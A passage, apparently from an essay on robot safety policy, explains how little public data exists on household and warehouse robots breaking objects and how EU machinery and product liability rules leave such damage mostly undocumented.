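Outsiders can't easily check how many of those mistakes do damage. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that even most people in AI can't try advanced robots themselves and have to rely on demonstration videos. A video may show the one success in 100 attempts. Some of the clearest figures on damage, such as Voigt and Haddadin's count of broken plugs, keys and other parts, come from laboratories, but we can learn little from them about damage during washing up or packing boxes.

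Official European statistics won't fill the gap, because they mainly cover harm to people. To decide which machines need stricter assessment, the Commission uses market surveillance reports, injury databases and statistics on accidents at work. An accident in which a warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm should appear in such data, but one in which it only breaks a pallet of cups probably won't.

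The companies that make and operate the robots are best placed to know how much damage the robots do. A warehouse operator can compare damaged stock with the robots' movements, and its insurer may see the larger claims. A home robot's manufacturer may have force readings and video from just before a cup broke, while the owner has only the broken cup. The machinery regulation requires some self-evolving machines to keep records of safety-related decisions for a year, but only so that national authorities can check compliance. To get such records, an owner would have to bring a liability claim and ask the court for them.

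The product liability directive will eventually add a little to the public record, because member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The database will almost certainly leave out disputes over objects as cheap as a cup, since few owners wouldpursue them to appeal, though it might include a case over an heirloom.
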